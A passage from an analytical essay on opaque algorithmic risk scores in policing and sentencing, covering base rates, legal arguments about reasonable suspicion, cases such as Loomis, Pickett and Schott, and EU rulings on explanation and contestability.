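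The flag does contain information, since it multiplies the odds of contraband by 90. But the odds started at 1 to 9,999, so they are still very low afterward. Some changes would help much more than others:

| Change to the system | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9% |
| Detect every driver with contraband | 1.0% |
| Flag 0.1% of innocent drivers instead of 1% | 8% |
| Flag 0.01% of innocent drivers | 47% |
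| Screen only a group in which 1 in 100 carries contraband | 48% |
| Require a second, independent check with the same error rates | 45% |

Detecting a larger share of smugglers hardly helps, because the wrong flags come from the huge number of innocent drivers. Raising the threshold reduces those flags but also lets more smugglers through. Screening a smaller group works only if the agency selects it using information that the classifier doesn't already use.

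A second check also has to add new information. An officer who notices that a flagged car is a rental adds nothing if the classifier has already counted the rental. Waiting for the driver to speed may provide a legal ground for a stop, as happens in some Border Patrol cases. But smugglers probably don't speed much more than other people, so the chance of finding contraband would still be about 0.9%.

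No court has to accept a particular percentage as reasonable suspicion, but 0.9% looks far too low. In *Floyd v. City of New York* (2013), a federal judge found that the city's stop-and-frisk program systematically violated the Constitution. Brennan-Marquez notes that 6% of those stops led to an arrest, which is several times better than the classifier would do. However, an arrest is a rough measure of whether a suspicion was correct, and the low arrest rate was only part of the case against the program.

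### Why an accurate score might not be a reason

A much better classifier would still face a different objection. Brennan-Marquez imagines a "Contraband Detector" that finds homes with illegal weapons and is right 80% of the time. It uses more than 100 inputs, and nobody can tell which ones produced a given result. It displays an address, 285 Court St., Apt. 2L, and the police ask a judge for a warrant. Their only evidence is the tool's track record. Brennan-Marquez thinks the judge should refuse, for these reasons:

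1. Officials may search or seize only if they can explain why the facts suggest wrongdoing, so that a judge can weigh their explanation against the best innocent one.
2. The judge can do this only if the facts are known, if someone can trace how they lead to the conclusion, and if they are detailed enough to compare different explanations.
3. The output of a tool that nobody can follow does not meet these conditions, however often it is right.
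4. The output therefore cannot justify a search by itself.

Publishing the model would not change this conclusion. Brennan-Marquez also excludes transparent tools that are too complex for a person to trace, so his argument applies to opacity caused by scale as well as by secrecy.

Brennan-Marquez finds support for requiring an explanation in *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979). Police with a warrant to search a tavern also searched its customers, and found heroin on Ventura Ybarra. The Supreme Court held that his presence there was not enough to justify searching him. Brennan-Marquez believes the result would have been the same if a study had shown that 51% of the tavern's weekday customers were involved with drugs. This is a guess, and he accepts that the justices may simply have doubted that the officers' inference was accurate.

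He also argues that a judge must protect more than accuracy. If the detector relied mainly on people's religion or political memberships, its results would be troubling even if they were usually right. A judge might learn of this from an explanation, but not from the 80% figure.

Writing about trials in 1986, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that evidence against a particular person should be causally connected to what that person did. A neighbor who reports a gun in Apartment 2L does so because she saw it there. The detector may have flagged the apartment because of an ammunition purchase, which would be connected to the gun in a similar way, or only because of the building's age and the resident's income. The judge doesn't know which because nobody can trace the result.

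David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher later proposed a test called sensitivity, which evidence passes if it would have been different had the accusation been false. If there had been no gun, the neighbor would have had nothing to report, but the detector might well have displayed the same address. They argue that sensitivity matters to the law mainly because of incentives. If the police will search a man's home whether or not he keeps an illegal gun, the threat of a search gives him no reason to get rid of it.

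### Testing the tool instead of explaining the result

In *A Mild Defense of Our New Machine Overlords*, Selbst (2017) agrees that suspicion requires an explanation, but argues that a black box still gives the judge something to examine. Engineers can describe their assumptions and training data, and experts can change the inputs and see how the output changes. He considers the Contraband Detector unrealistic because the judge in the story learns only how often it is right.

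Selbst also thinks a good model can take innocent explanations into account. Brennan-Marquez gives the example of a home that uses ten times the average amount of electricity, which could mean drug production or a computer server in the spare room. If the training data show which homes have servers, the model can learn to give those homes lower scores. This weakens the claim that an opaque score ignores innocent explanations, but only for explanations that are in the data. If a server appears in no database, a judge can ask about it only if told about the electricity use, and not if given just an address.

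Coglianese and Lehr (2019), in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, disagree with an earlier step in Brennan-Marquez's argument. They argue that American law does not generally require agencies to explain each result intuitively. An agency can usually justify a tool by showing that it serves a valid purpose, works in tests, and is being used as intended. To satisfy due process, the agency would give the affected person the data it holds about them, the tool's error rate on test cases, and proof that the program ran correctly.

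Courts have accepted similar justifications for other complex models. When Alaska challenged a federal forecast that its beluga whales were at risk of extinction, a court upheld the forecast after examining how scientists had tested and reviewed the model. Coglianese and Lehr also compare an algorithm to a thermometer. An inspector who penalizes a restaurant for storing food at the wrong temperature has to show that the thermometer is accurate and was used properly, but is not expected to explain how it works.

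This is a strong argument for many government decisions, such as which tax returns to audit. It also requires agencies to publish error rates, which would be a large improvement on a secret flag. But the published rate has to be the share of flags that are wrong. An agency could truthfully report that its highway classifier is 99% accurate even though 99% of its flags are wrong, and a driver who has been pulled over needs to know the second figure.

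The thermometer comparison works less well for suspicion. A thermometer reads high because the food is warm and would read lower if the food were cold, so it passes the sensitivity test. A classifier infers contraband from other facts, which could be the same if the car held none. In addition, Coglianese and Lehr are writing about administrative agencies in general and do not claim to have settled what police need for a search or an arrest.

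Even a thoroughly tested tool may fail to give a person the reasons they are owed. In *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, Sarid and Ben-Zvi argue that officials respect people's agency by giving them adequate reasons, and that inscrutable predictions compromise this respect. A defender of the tool can answer that a person gains little from hearing a good reason for a search that a more accurate method would have avoided. In *Assessing Automated Administration*, Coglianese and Lai emphasize that human judgment has well-documented errors and biases, so the fair comparison is with the officials the tool would assist or replace.

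### Officers' hunches are opaque too

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues against requiring more transparency from algorithms than from people. Human decisions often depend on intuition, and people invent reasons afterward without realizing it. Nobody asks a judge for a record of the brain activity behind a ruling. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that algorithmic decisions should come with the kind of reasons people give each other, and that demanding a full account of an algorithm's internal workings asks too much. The double standard seems common. In three experiments by Bonezzi and colleagues (2022), people demanded less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms.

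This objection does not defeat Brennan-Marquez, because he asks for reasons that a judge can test rather than a true account of how each suspicion arose, which many officers could not give either. The agents who stopped Sokolow may have acted on a feeling they could not describe, but a court could still check whether he had paid in cash. *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* proposes avoiding the double standard by tying the need for an explanation to the decision instead of to whoever makes it. A stop would then require the same justification whether an officer or a program picked out the car.

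In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill defends holding machines to a higher standard than people. He argues that human opacity is stable and much the same in everyone, so people know roughly what to expect from it. Opaque programs differ from one another and change quickly, and they may discriminate in new ways that are harder to notice.

The comparison is less favorable to humans in immigration detention, where ICE officers objected to far more low-danger ratings just after their union endorsed Donald Trump. A fixed classifier would at least have given the same file the same score before and after the endorsement. Hill's concern about new forms of discrimination is harder to dismiss, because an agency can apply one faulty model to millions of people before anyone finds the fault.

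### Error rates against good stories

Some legal scholars argue that a suspicion is justified if the method that produced it has a good record of being right. Brennan-Marquez discusses several of them, including Christopher Slobogin and Jane Bambauer. They argue that all evidence is statistical. When an officer says that a weaving driver seemed drunk, the officer is relying on a generalization about why cars weave. They conclude that courts should ask how often a method finds wrongdoing and how many innocent people it affects.

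The New York stops show the appeal of judging stops by their results. Officers had to record their reasons on a form, and the two they chose most often were "furtive movements" and "high crime area". One officer testified that a furtive movement could include changing direction or stuttering. On 36% of the forms, officers did not identify a suspected crime. Reasons like these are easy to give and hard to disprove, but anyone can count how many stops led to an arrest.

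Requiring officers to explain their suspicion could also increase the number of innocent people the police search. Suppose police find an illegal gun in 80% of the homes a detector flags, but in only 10% of the homes they search based on a convincing explanation. To find 100 guns, they would have to search 125 homes using the detector, including 25 with no gun, or 1,000 homes using explanations, including 900 with no gun. A judge who rejects the detector but accepts the explanations would allow 875 more mistaken searches.

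Brennan-Marquez replies that statistical facts can still support an explanation of a particular case, and that the explanation lets a judge protect values besides accuracy. This answers the claim that individual suspicion is an illusion, but it does not make those 875 searches acceptable, so courts should not treat a plausible explanation as sufficient either. They could require the police to report how often similar explanations have been right.

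Brennan-Marquez allows officers to use a tool's output as one fact among others, as they use a drug dog's alert, provided that people can understand the output. Courts usually accept a trained dog's alert, but they still look at the circumstances, such as whether extreme heat could have affected the dog. An unexplained flag could perhaps have a smaller role, as a reason to look more closely at public information before deciding whether to stop a car. Officers would then need new evidence to justify the stop, and a judge could examine that evidence in the usual way.

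### When the prediction is about the future

A roadside search shows within minutes whether the suspicion was right. Detention before trial or deportation usually rests partly on a prediction that someone will flee or commit a crime, and no one can observe what a detained person would have done if released. Those outcomes are often much more common than contraband on a highway, so a larger share of high scores can be right, but each mistake does far more harm. If a court jailed a group like the suspects whom Durham's HART tool rated high risk for two years, about two-thirds of them would not have had a serious offense recorded in that time if they had been free.

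Thomson's requirement of a causal connection would rule out a judge's prediction that a defendant is dangerous as well as a machine's, because a crime that has not happened cannot have caused any of the evidence for it. The requirement would therefore rule out most preventive detention. A country that allows such detention already lets officials reason from what similar people have done, even when they express the result in words rather than as a score.

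The case for using a tested score is therefore stronger for detention than for a search, as long as the score is more accurate than the official. But the person still needs a chance to respond. If a points table counts a missed court date against a defendant, he can prove he was in the hospital that day, and the judge can decide how much the missed date should count. If the score combines thousands of weak signals, he can correct an error in one of them, but he and the judge may have no way to discuss whether the rest justify keeping him in jail.

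## How opacity blocks a challenge

To correct an error in a score, a person first has to know that an official used one. Next they need to see the data behind the score, and then the logic that turned the data into a result. After that they need a way to test the result, and finally a court or official with the power to change the outcome. Someone who can't complete one step usually can't use the later ones.

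### Learning that there was a flag

Most drivers whom the Border Patrol flags probably never get past the first step of a challenge. A federal agent passes on a tip, a local officer finds a traffic violation, and the police report describes the violation. Tau and Burke found that officers call these "whisper" or "wall" stops because they wall off the federal tip from the reason given to the driver. Joel Babb, the deputy who stopped Alek Schott, testified that he typically writes "subsequent to prior knowledge" in his reports. A defense lawyer who read that phrase would have little reason to think of cameras or algorithms.

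In *Whren v. United States* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a stop for a genuine traffic violation is constitutional whatever the officer's real motive. In February 2025, police in Kingsville, Texas, stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, a driver for a small trucking company, for driving 50 mph in a 45 mph zone. The Border Patrol had asked for the stop. If he was speeding, proving that the Border Patrol's suspicion was baseless would probably not have made the stop unlawful.

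Schott was in a better position because he had a dashboard camera. His lawsuit, the Institute for Justice's *Original Complaint for Declaratory, Injunctive, and Retrospective Relief* (2023), cites video of him staying in his lane. The litigation also revealed details of the tip. According to STL.News' *Jury Finds Bexar County Violated Driver’s Rights* (2026), intelligence staff had labeled his trip a "one-day turnaround", a pattern that officers sometimes associate with trafficking, and had noted that he dropped off a woman at a hotel. He had taken her to a product demonstration. Babb had deleted the group chat that carried the tip, but Schott's lawyers recovered some of the messages.

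On September 28, 2026, the jury found that Bexar County had stopped Schott without lawful cause, held him too long and searched his truck unlawfully. Its lawyer said the county would file motions against the verdict and explore an appeal. The jury judged what the deputies did with the tip, so its verdict does not make license plate readers or the Border Patrol's algorithm unconstitutional.

Such tips also come from financial data. In September 2026, 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* revealed that the Border Patrol's Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams study people's finances and other data and send names to local police. One of the people they picked out was Kyle Olson, the Montana driver whose license plate was supposedly obstructed. The New Republic's *Secret DHS Unit Pulling People Over Based on Their Financial Data* quotes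 the agent responsible, who had told the Montana Highway Patrol about "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity". Officers found cannabis in the car. According to Pplware's *Governo está a usar dados financeiros dos cidadãos*, Olson faces charges of driving under the influence and possessing marijuana with intent to distribute.

In the WVIA interview, the host objected to the reporter Joseph Cox that the method had worked. Cox agreed this was a fair point but noted that the same kind of prediction had led police to Schott, who was innocent. One success means little without a count of the failures, and the people involved give very different impressions of how often the method fails. A former agent told Tau and Burke that the plate program in California found contraband 85% of the time once he had learned which patterns to look for. A former official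 elsewhere knew of no seizure based solely on plate patterns. Babb, after finding nothing in Schott's truck, said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". If police reports recorded every flag, someone could work out which account is right.

Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the Border Patrol's parent agency, says that a strict policy framework, federal law and the Constitution govern its plate readers, and that its predictive work follows the law and respects privacy. It refuses to discuss its data sources or criteria, saying that disclosure could compromise investigations and endanger agents. All of this may be true, but a driver who doesn't know he was flagged can't find out whether agents followed the policy in his case. Secrecy alone causes this problem, so he would face it even if the algorithm were a short checklist.

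### Seeing the data

Olson did learn about the flag, from a government document about his stop, but he then ran into the second obstacle, which is again caused by secrecy. CBP will not say what financial activity it monitors, and EPIC's *CBP’s Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data* adds that the agency refuses to say how it obtained the records. The New Republic reports that Olson's cannabis came from his job at a licensed farm in California. If the suspicious "pattern" was just his wages from that farm, he could have explained them easily, but he would first have had to guess that they were the problem.

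Courts recognized the danger of hidden data long before they dealt with algorithms. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), the US Supreme Court set aside a death sentence that a judge had based partly on a report the defense had not fully seen. The main opinion's reason was that the defendant had had no opportunity to deny or explain the information. Wisconsin's courts later applied the same principle to lesser sentences, since nobody is better placed than the defendant to notice mistakes in a report about himself. The principle became central when a Wisconsin defendant objected to his COMPAS scores.

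### Seeing the logic: *State v. Loomis*

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors also linked him to a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The judge considered his COMPAS scores and imposed sentences that added up to 11 years, six of them in confinement. Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court (2016) considered three arguments:

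1. The company that made COMPAS treated its weights as a trade secret, so he could not check whether his scores were accurate.
2. Using the scores violated his right to an individualized sentence.
3. COMPAS improperly took his sex into account.

The court ruled against him. On the first argument, it pointed out that he could see his scores and a list of 21 questions and answers, including one that listed 12 earlier arrests. He could have disputed any of these, so his case differed from *Gardner*.

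This answers Loomis's complaint about the data, but he also objected that he could not see how COMPAS turned the data into a score. Even if he had proved that the correct number of arrests was 11, he could not have shown that his score would change. His expert witness testified that judges did not know whether COMPAS compared a defendant with people in Wisconsin, New York or California. The company has since said that its risk score uses only six inputs. If so, Loomis could have corrected other answers without affecting that score.

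The court did restrict how judges use the scores, and the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) reproduces the rules. A judge may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, or treat it as the deciding factor in whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every presentence report that includes a COMPAS assessment must carry written warnings about the secrecy of the method, the concern that the tool's risk factors correlate with race, and the fact that Wisconsin had not tested the tool on its own population.

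The warnings may make a judge more cautious about COMPAS in general, but they can't help a judge tell an accurate score from an inaccurate one. The demand for independent reasons can also make a sentence harder to challenge. Loomis's sentencing judge said the score only corroborated other findings and that the sentence would have been the same without it. Once a judge has said this, even proof that the score was wrong might not get the defendant a new sentence.

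### Seeing the code: *State v. Pickett*

Five years later, a New Jersey appeals court ordered the kind of disclosure that Loomis wanted. In April 2017, two police officers in Jersey City watched two men fire into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Prosecutors relied partly on TrueAllele, a program that estimates how likely a person is to have contributed to a mixed DNA sample. The program linked Corey Pickett to a revolver and a ski mask. His lawyers asked for the source code, but the trial judge refused.

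The Appellate Division of the New Jersey Superior Court reversed that decision in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). It ordered access to the code, test records, bug reports and change logs, under a protective order that stops the defense from passing them on. A defendant has to show a particular need for the material. The judge considers whether the request has a rational basis, including expert support; how specific it is; how the court can protect the company's property; and anything else relevant to the case.

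The court relied on outside reviews of other forensic programs. Reviewers found significant errors in the code of a breathalyzer used in New Jersey. Another review found that a DNA program New York City had used in thousands of prosecutions was unreliable and did not work as intended. According to the opinion, analysts also found errors in STRmix, a rival to TrueAllele. STRmix (2021) responded that several briefs in the case contained incorrect statements about its software.

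Courts elsewhere had refused similar requests because they considered validation studies, which compare a program's results with known answers, a better test than reading code. Criminal Legal News reports that the New Jersey judges rejected this reasoning and noted that later courts had repeated it without much scrutiny. According to a filing to the state's Supreme Court, published by Cybergenetics, the company behind TrueAllele, the judges disregarded numerous validation studies and peer-reviewed articles. Pickett's lawyers had not asked the court to ignore such studies, but objected that TrueAllele's developer had been involved in them and that none had independently checked whether the code did what the published method required.

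Pickett succeeded where Loomis failed partly because of the stage his case had reached. The judge in New Jersey had to decide whether expert evidence was reliable enough for a trial. The usual rules of evidence do not apply at a sentencing hearing like the one in Loomis, and a police flag may never reach a court as evidence. Pickett also had a systems engineer who had reviewed similar programs and could specify which records were needed. A defendant without such an expert may fail to show a particular need for the records, and would then lose because of the form of opacity that comes from a lack of technical skill.

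### What the code would leave open

Reading a program's code shows whether it follows its specification. TrueAllele's specification is a mathematical model of how DNA samples behave, so a reviewer can compare the code with the model and find bugs. A learned classifier, however, gets its weights from training, and no document states what the weight for a late fuel stop should be. The code that applies the weights may be a few lines of multiplication and addition with no mistakes.

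The traveler's 12 facts were each recorded ten times. His lawyer could obtain the code and all the weights under a protective order, and an expert could confirm that the program added the weights correctly without noticing that it had counted each fact ten times.

Disclosure would still reveal some faults, such as a banned signal or an outdated version of the model. But for a classifier with opacity of scale, the argument that lost in *Pickett* becomes stronger, because independent tests on people like the defendant would reveal more about the classifier's reliability than its code would. Secrecy kept Schott, Olson and Loomis from getting far enough for scale to matter, but opacity of scale would remain even if an agency ended the secrecy.

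### When equally good models disagree

Testing can also reveal that a result depended on an arbitrary choice. Suppose a border agency has records of 100 earlier stops:

| Took the back road | Returned within a day | Stops | Contraband found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 20 | 16 |
| Yes | No | 10 | 5 |
| No | Yes | 10 | 5 |
| No | No | 60 | 3 |

One model flags every car that took the back road, and another flags every car that returned within a day. Each gets 83 of the 100 stops right, but they disagree about 20 of the cars. For example, the first model flags a driver who took the back road and stayed away for a week, and the second does not. Since the models are equally accurate, accuracy is no reason to prefer either one. This is an example of predictive multiplicity.

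There are far more ways to build a model with thousands of signals than with a few, and many of the choices are trivial. For example, starting training from different random numbers can produce different weights. A driver who sees only the deployed model can't know whether a similar one would have classified him differently.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, turn this into a ground for reversing a decision. They first argue that ordinary explanations are too weak to justify a reversal. A counterfactual might show that a driver would have avoided a flag with one fewer fuel stop, and he could object that two nearly identical drivers deserve the same result. Even if he is right, the model may have been wrong about the other driver, who should have been flagged too. Similarly, if LIME shows a signal pushing the score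 in an implausible direction, the model is probably inaccurate for some people with similar files, but its decision about this person could still be correct.

They propose three kinds of evidence that bear on the person's own case. The first is a count of how often equally good models disagree about them. The agency would repeat its training process many times, varying only the choices that its developers could reasonably have made differently, and run the person's file through every resulting model. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, if the file is accurate:

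chance of a wrong decision ≥ the smaller of (share of models that flag, share that do not)

Here a decision is "wrong" if it differs from the one the agency's chosen threshold would require, given the person's true probability based on the signals in the file. Suppose 65 of 100 models flag a driver and 35 do not. Then 35 models are wrong if he should be flagged and 65 are wrong if he should not, so a model drawn at random has at least a 35% chance of being wrong about him. The agency could answer this only by giving a good reason to prefer the model it used.

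The result is useful because it applies to models of any size and does not require anyone to understand them. But the proof does not establish how much disagreement is too much, and disagreement from one model out of 100 would hardly justify a reversal. Agreement does not prove accuracy either. If the agency trained every model on the same duplicated records with a method that counts each copy separately, all 100 could confidently flag the traveler whose real risk is 0.4%.

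The second kind of evidence is **incorrect data**. If a person proves that an entry is false and correcting it changes the model's result, the agency has to reverse the decision or admit that it does not trust its model. People would therefore need to see their data and rerun the model with corrections. As with counterfactuals, this helps little when the file contains many weak signals.

**Overruling evidence** is information that the model never had. In an example from Freiesleben and colleagues, a professor accuses a student of cheating but then considers the handwritten notes and earlier drafts that the student presents. These would not affect the output of a model with a fixed set of signals. In Schott's case, such evidence might have been an e-mail confirming the product demonstration. This seems the most promising of the three for someone at the roadside, because it requires no access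 to the model, only an officer who will say what the suspicion is and listen to the response.

All three hold the agency to its own standards, so a driver could not use them to argue that the threshold is too low. In the highway example, fewer than 1% of flags were right, but an innocent driver's flag might still count as correct given his signals, because the agency had chosen to accept that many false alarms. He would have to challenge that choice under constitutional law.

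### A right to run the model

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, also considers explanations insufficient, but based on legal disputes. Stewart collected 168 cases about algorithmic decisions from 19 countries and recorded whether the people affected had obtained evidence about the system. Among the resolved cases, 101 of the 109 with at least partial evidence succeeded, compared with one of the 11 without it. The quality of the explanation they received made almost no difference. With evidence, the success rate was over 90% whether the explanation was detailed, partial or absent.

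These figures exaggerate how much evidence helps plaintiffs, and Stewart accepts that they don't show causation. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and judges may grant access more readily when a claim already looks strong. One person did all the coding. In borderline cases, Stewart also coded plaintiffs as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and such plaintiffs probably have a better case to begin with. Still, four people received detailed explanations but no evidence, and all four lost, which fits what happened to Loomis.

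Stewart proposes a remedy called counterfactual interrogation, which is a right to test the system. After an adverse decision, a person would have 30 days to request access to the version of the model that made it. They could submit up to 50 altered versions of their file and see the scores, but not the model's code or weights. As in Huang and Grote's proposal, the person would choose what to change. They could appeal if, for example, a change that should be irrelevant reversed the result or moved their ranking by more than 15 percentile points. The organization would then have to justify the difference.

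The organization could not avoid explaining the score by saying that a human made the final decision. Stewart argues that if the score influenced the official, the organization should explain why the score is so sensitive, and if it did not, why it uses the score at all. It would have been useful to ask Loomis's sentencing judge the same question.

With 50 tests, the traveler could remove only a quarter of his 200 signals one at a time, and each removal would change his probability by about one percentage point. He would do better to remove whole groups of signals, such as everything from one database. Most people would need a statistician to design such tests, so a right that Stewart describes as self-service would in practice favor those who have help.

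### What a police agency would have to provide

Neither proposal would require a police agency to publish its model. To count how often models disagree, the agency would need the original training data and staff who could repeat the training, and an agency that bought its software might have neither. If the Border Patrol's system turned out to be a list of rules that agents wrote, there would be no training to repeat. Stewart's proposal needs less technical work but more record-keeping. The agency would have to save the model and log its decisions for three years, and if it lost the evidence, the reviewer could assume that the evidence was unfavorable to the agency. Both proposals also depend on the person knowing about the decision, so neither would help a driver who thinks he was stopped for speeding.

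The main objection to disclosure is that it helps people evade detection. CBP made this argument when Tau and Burke requested records in Texas, claiming that their release would let people anticipate weaknesses in a police department. The argument is plausible for some information. A smuggler could use a list of the cameras that photographed a car to learn which roads to avoid. Even if he learned only that a stop followed a plate flag, he would know to change his route or his car.

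Notice does less harm if it comes later, for instance when prosecutors file charges or when the police close the case without charges. Drivers also already know that the cameras exist. An agency could disclose that a plate flag led to the stop and what kind of travel caused the flag, while withholding exact locations. Telling a driver that 35 of 100 models would not have flagged him would barely help a smuggler avoid being flagged.

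Testing is riskier, and the risk depends on the model's size. The three-signal highway classifier can receive only eight different files, so 50 queries would be enough to reveal how it responds to each one. A model with thousands of signals is much harder to map, so Stewart considers a limit of 50 queries per person sufficient. But a smuggling ring with 20 flagged drivers could pool 1,000 queries. The agency's case for refusing direct tests is therefore strongest when its model is simple.

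Stewart would give people full access in criminal justice cases but let only licensed representatives run tests in national security cases. The Border Patrol's plate program could count as either, and CBP already cites national security when it declines to give details. A representative bound by secrecy, as in *Pickett*, seems a reasonable compromise. The representative could try a different car, route or name and report whether the program still flagged the driver, without telling the driver where the cameras are.

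### Finding someone who can act

Good evidence helps only if someone with authority considers it. Schott first complained to the sheriff's office, which found no violation, according to Police1. He then sued, and the verdict came more than three years later. To hold the county liable, he had to prove that its policy or custom caused the violation, not just that one deputy had behaved badly. Few drivers could afford to bring a case like his, since he asked for only $76 and relied on lawyers from a nonprofit firm.

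Gutierrez Lugo never got a ruling on the flag. Officers found no contraband in his truck but arrested him over several thousand dollars in cash, which his employer said belonged to customers. Prosecutors brought no charges and eventually dropped their attempt to keep the money and the vehicle. His employer estimates that it spent $20,000 on legal fees. Former officials told Tau and Burke that in other cases the Border Patrol has even proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing its plate readers. Dropping charges helps the defendant, but it also ends a case in which a judge might have examined the program.

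This failure results partly from secrecy and partly from the split of responsibility between agencies. The federal agents chose whom to flag, but the jury found against the county that acted on their tip. Texas Public Radio reports that Schott's lawyers now plan to ask the judge to stop the sheriff's office from making such stops. That order would bind Bexar County, but federal agents could still send the same kind of tip to a deputy in the next county.

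## What the law makes governments explain, and who can check

The Texas order binds only one county. More generally, what governments owe the people their software singles out depends on statutes, constitutional rulings and, for US federal agencies, instructions from the White House budget office. European courts have dealt with opacity more directly than American ones, but their strictest ruling is about air passengers, and their fullest description of an adequate explanation comes from a case about a phone contract.

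### Air passengers and police databases

Under a 2016 directive, airlines pass passengers' booking data to national authorities in the EU. The authorities check the data against databases and preset criteria, looking for people connected to terrorism or serious crime. A Belgian human rights group challenged Belgium's version of this system, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on it in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). According to *CJEU Case C-817/19*, a summary from the EU's agency for fundamental rights, the court called the screening "continuous, untargeted and systematic" but upheld the directive on a narrow reading that requires officials to review matches individually, without relying on automated means.

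Because the directive requires criteria set in advance, the court also barred authorities from using self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. It added that AI can be too opaque for anyone to find out why a program flagged a particular passenger. A passenger who can't learn the reason may be unable to challenge the match in court, and EU law guarantees an effective remedy. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* quotes the two relevant paragraphs. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, notes that the court also stressed how hard it is to challenge discrimination by an algorithm.

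The reason for the ban also applies to some systems that the ban may not cover. The ban clearly covers a program that adjusts its own weights after every flight. But developers usually train a classifier once and leave it unchanged until someone decides to retrain it, as Durham's police did with HART. Its criteria are fixed in advance, even though no person chose them, so the ban as worded may not apply. Yet a forest with 4.2 million decision points is just as hard to explain whether it changed last night or two years ago, and a passenger it flagged would have the same trouble in court. According to another Verfassungsblog (2023) article, the exact scope of the ban is debatable, and it is clear only that the court insists on meaningful human intervention.

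In *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court treated opacity as a matter of degree. The case concerned two state laws that let police link separate databases and search them for connections between people. Police in Hesse did this thousands of times a year on a platform called hessenDATA, while Hamburg had not yet used its power. The court accepted that such analysis can be lawful and can find evidence of planned crimes that police would otherwise miss. But it held that the more the analysis intrudes on people, the stronger the grounds police need. The intrusion is greater when the software can reveal more about people, is more prone to error or discrimination, or makes links that are harder to retrace.

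Both laws failed this test because they put almost no limit on the data or methods police could use. They would have allowed self-learning systems and forecasts of how dangerous a particular person is. The police did not yet have the technology for such unlimited analysis, but the court judged the laws by what they permitted. It required an identifiable danger to something as important as life or liberty before police could use powers that broad.

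The court struck down Hamburg's provision immediately but let Hesse keep its own, under conditions, until September 30, 2023, at the latest. One condition required officers to explain in writing, for each analysis, why the case qualified and why the data were suitable. A judge can review this explanation even if nobody can retrace how the software connected two people. But it covers only the decision to run the search, and someone whom the search wrongly connects to a suspect would also need an explanation of the result.

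A sliding scale seems more realistic than a ban, since it lets police use hard-to-explain methods if the threat is serious enough. But officers are also likely to respond most forcefully to serious threats, so a person flagged by mistake would face both the methods that are hardest to explain and the most dangerous police response.

### An explanation instead of a formula

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) describes what an explanation of an automated decision should contain. The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month after the credit company Dun & Bradstreet rated her automatically. The EU's general data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had weighted certain facts about her equally. It also gave her a score that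 showed very good credit, although the operator had refused her for having bad credit.

A court in Vienna had to decide what else the company must disclose to CK, and appointed an expert. Under the expert's approach, the company would have had to give CK her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. To let her check this information, the company would also have had to list the scores the same rule produced in the six months before and after hers.

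The CJEU, however, held that CK had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. The company could not cite the complexity of its calculations as an excuse. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

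The CJEU also restricted the use of trade secrecy. Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal a business secret. The court ruled that no country may decide the matter in advance like this. A company that claims secrecy has to show the material to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see.

The phrase "actually applied" would probably rule out some post-hoc explanations. A simple imitation that reproduces a model's scores using different signals, as Rudin argues ProPublica's formula for COMPAS did, doesn't describe the procedure applied to anyone. The phrase would also rule out a claim that signals were weighted equally if they weren't.

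For a score with opacity of scale, it is hard to meet all the court's requirements at once. Giving the traveler with 200 signals all his weights would be accurate but not concise, and a concise list of ten would leave out 92% of the evidence against him. The court did not say what an operator should do if no account is both short and complete. A counterfactual seems the easiest way to comply, but it would also be incomplete. The agency could name 17 signals whose removal would have prevented the flag without telling the traveler anything about the other 103 that counted against him.

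It is also uncertain how much this helps someone in a police cell. The case was about private credit scoring, and the GDPR right it interprets concerns decisions that software makes alone. The same court had already held in *SCHUFA Holding* (2023) that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws heavily on it, so having a person make the final decision doesn't always avoid the rule. But a separate directive governs police data. It also restricts fully automated decisions, but its list of what people may ask to see does not include the logic behind them. A national court could still use the reasoning from CK's case, because the right to an effective remedy, which the CJEU relied on for air passengers, also binds the police.

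### The AI Act's ban and its right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act restricts predictive policing by banning the use of AI systems to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime when the assessment is based solely on profiling or on the person's personality traits. The law firm Wiggin quotes an example from the European Commission's guidance, in which a police force predicts criminal behavior using only people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status.

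The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that police may use AI to support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. To prevent evasion, the Commission's guidance requires any additional element to be real, substantial and meaningful. The Act also allows predictions about administrative offenses, and about places if they don't profile individuals. It doesn't cover systems used only for national security.

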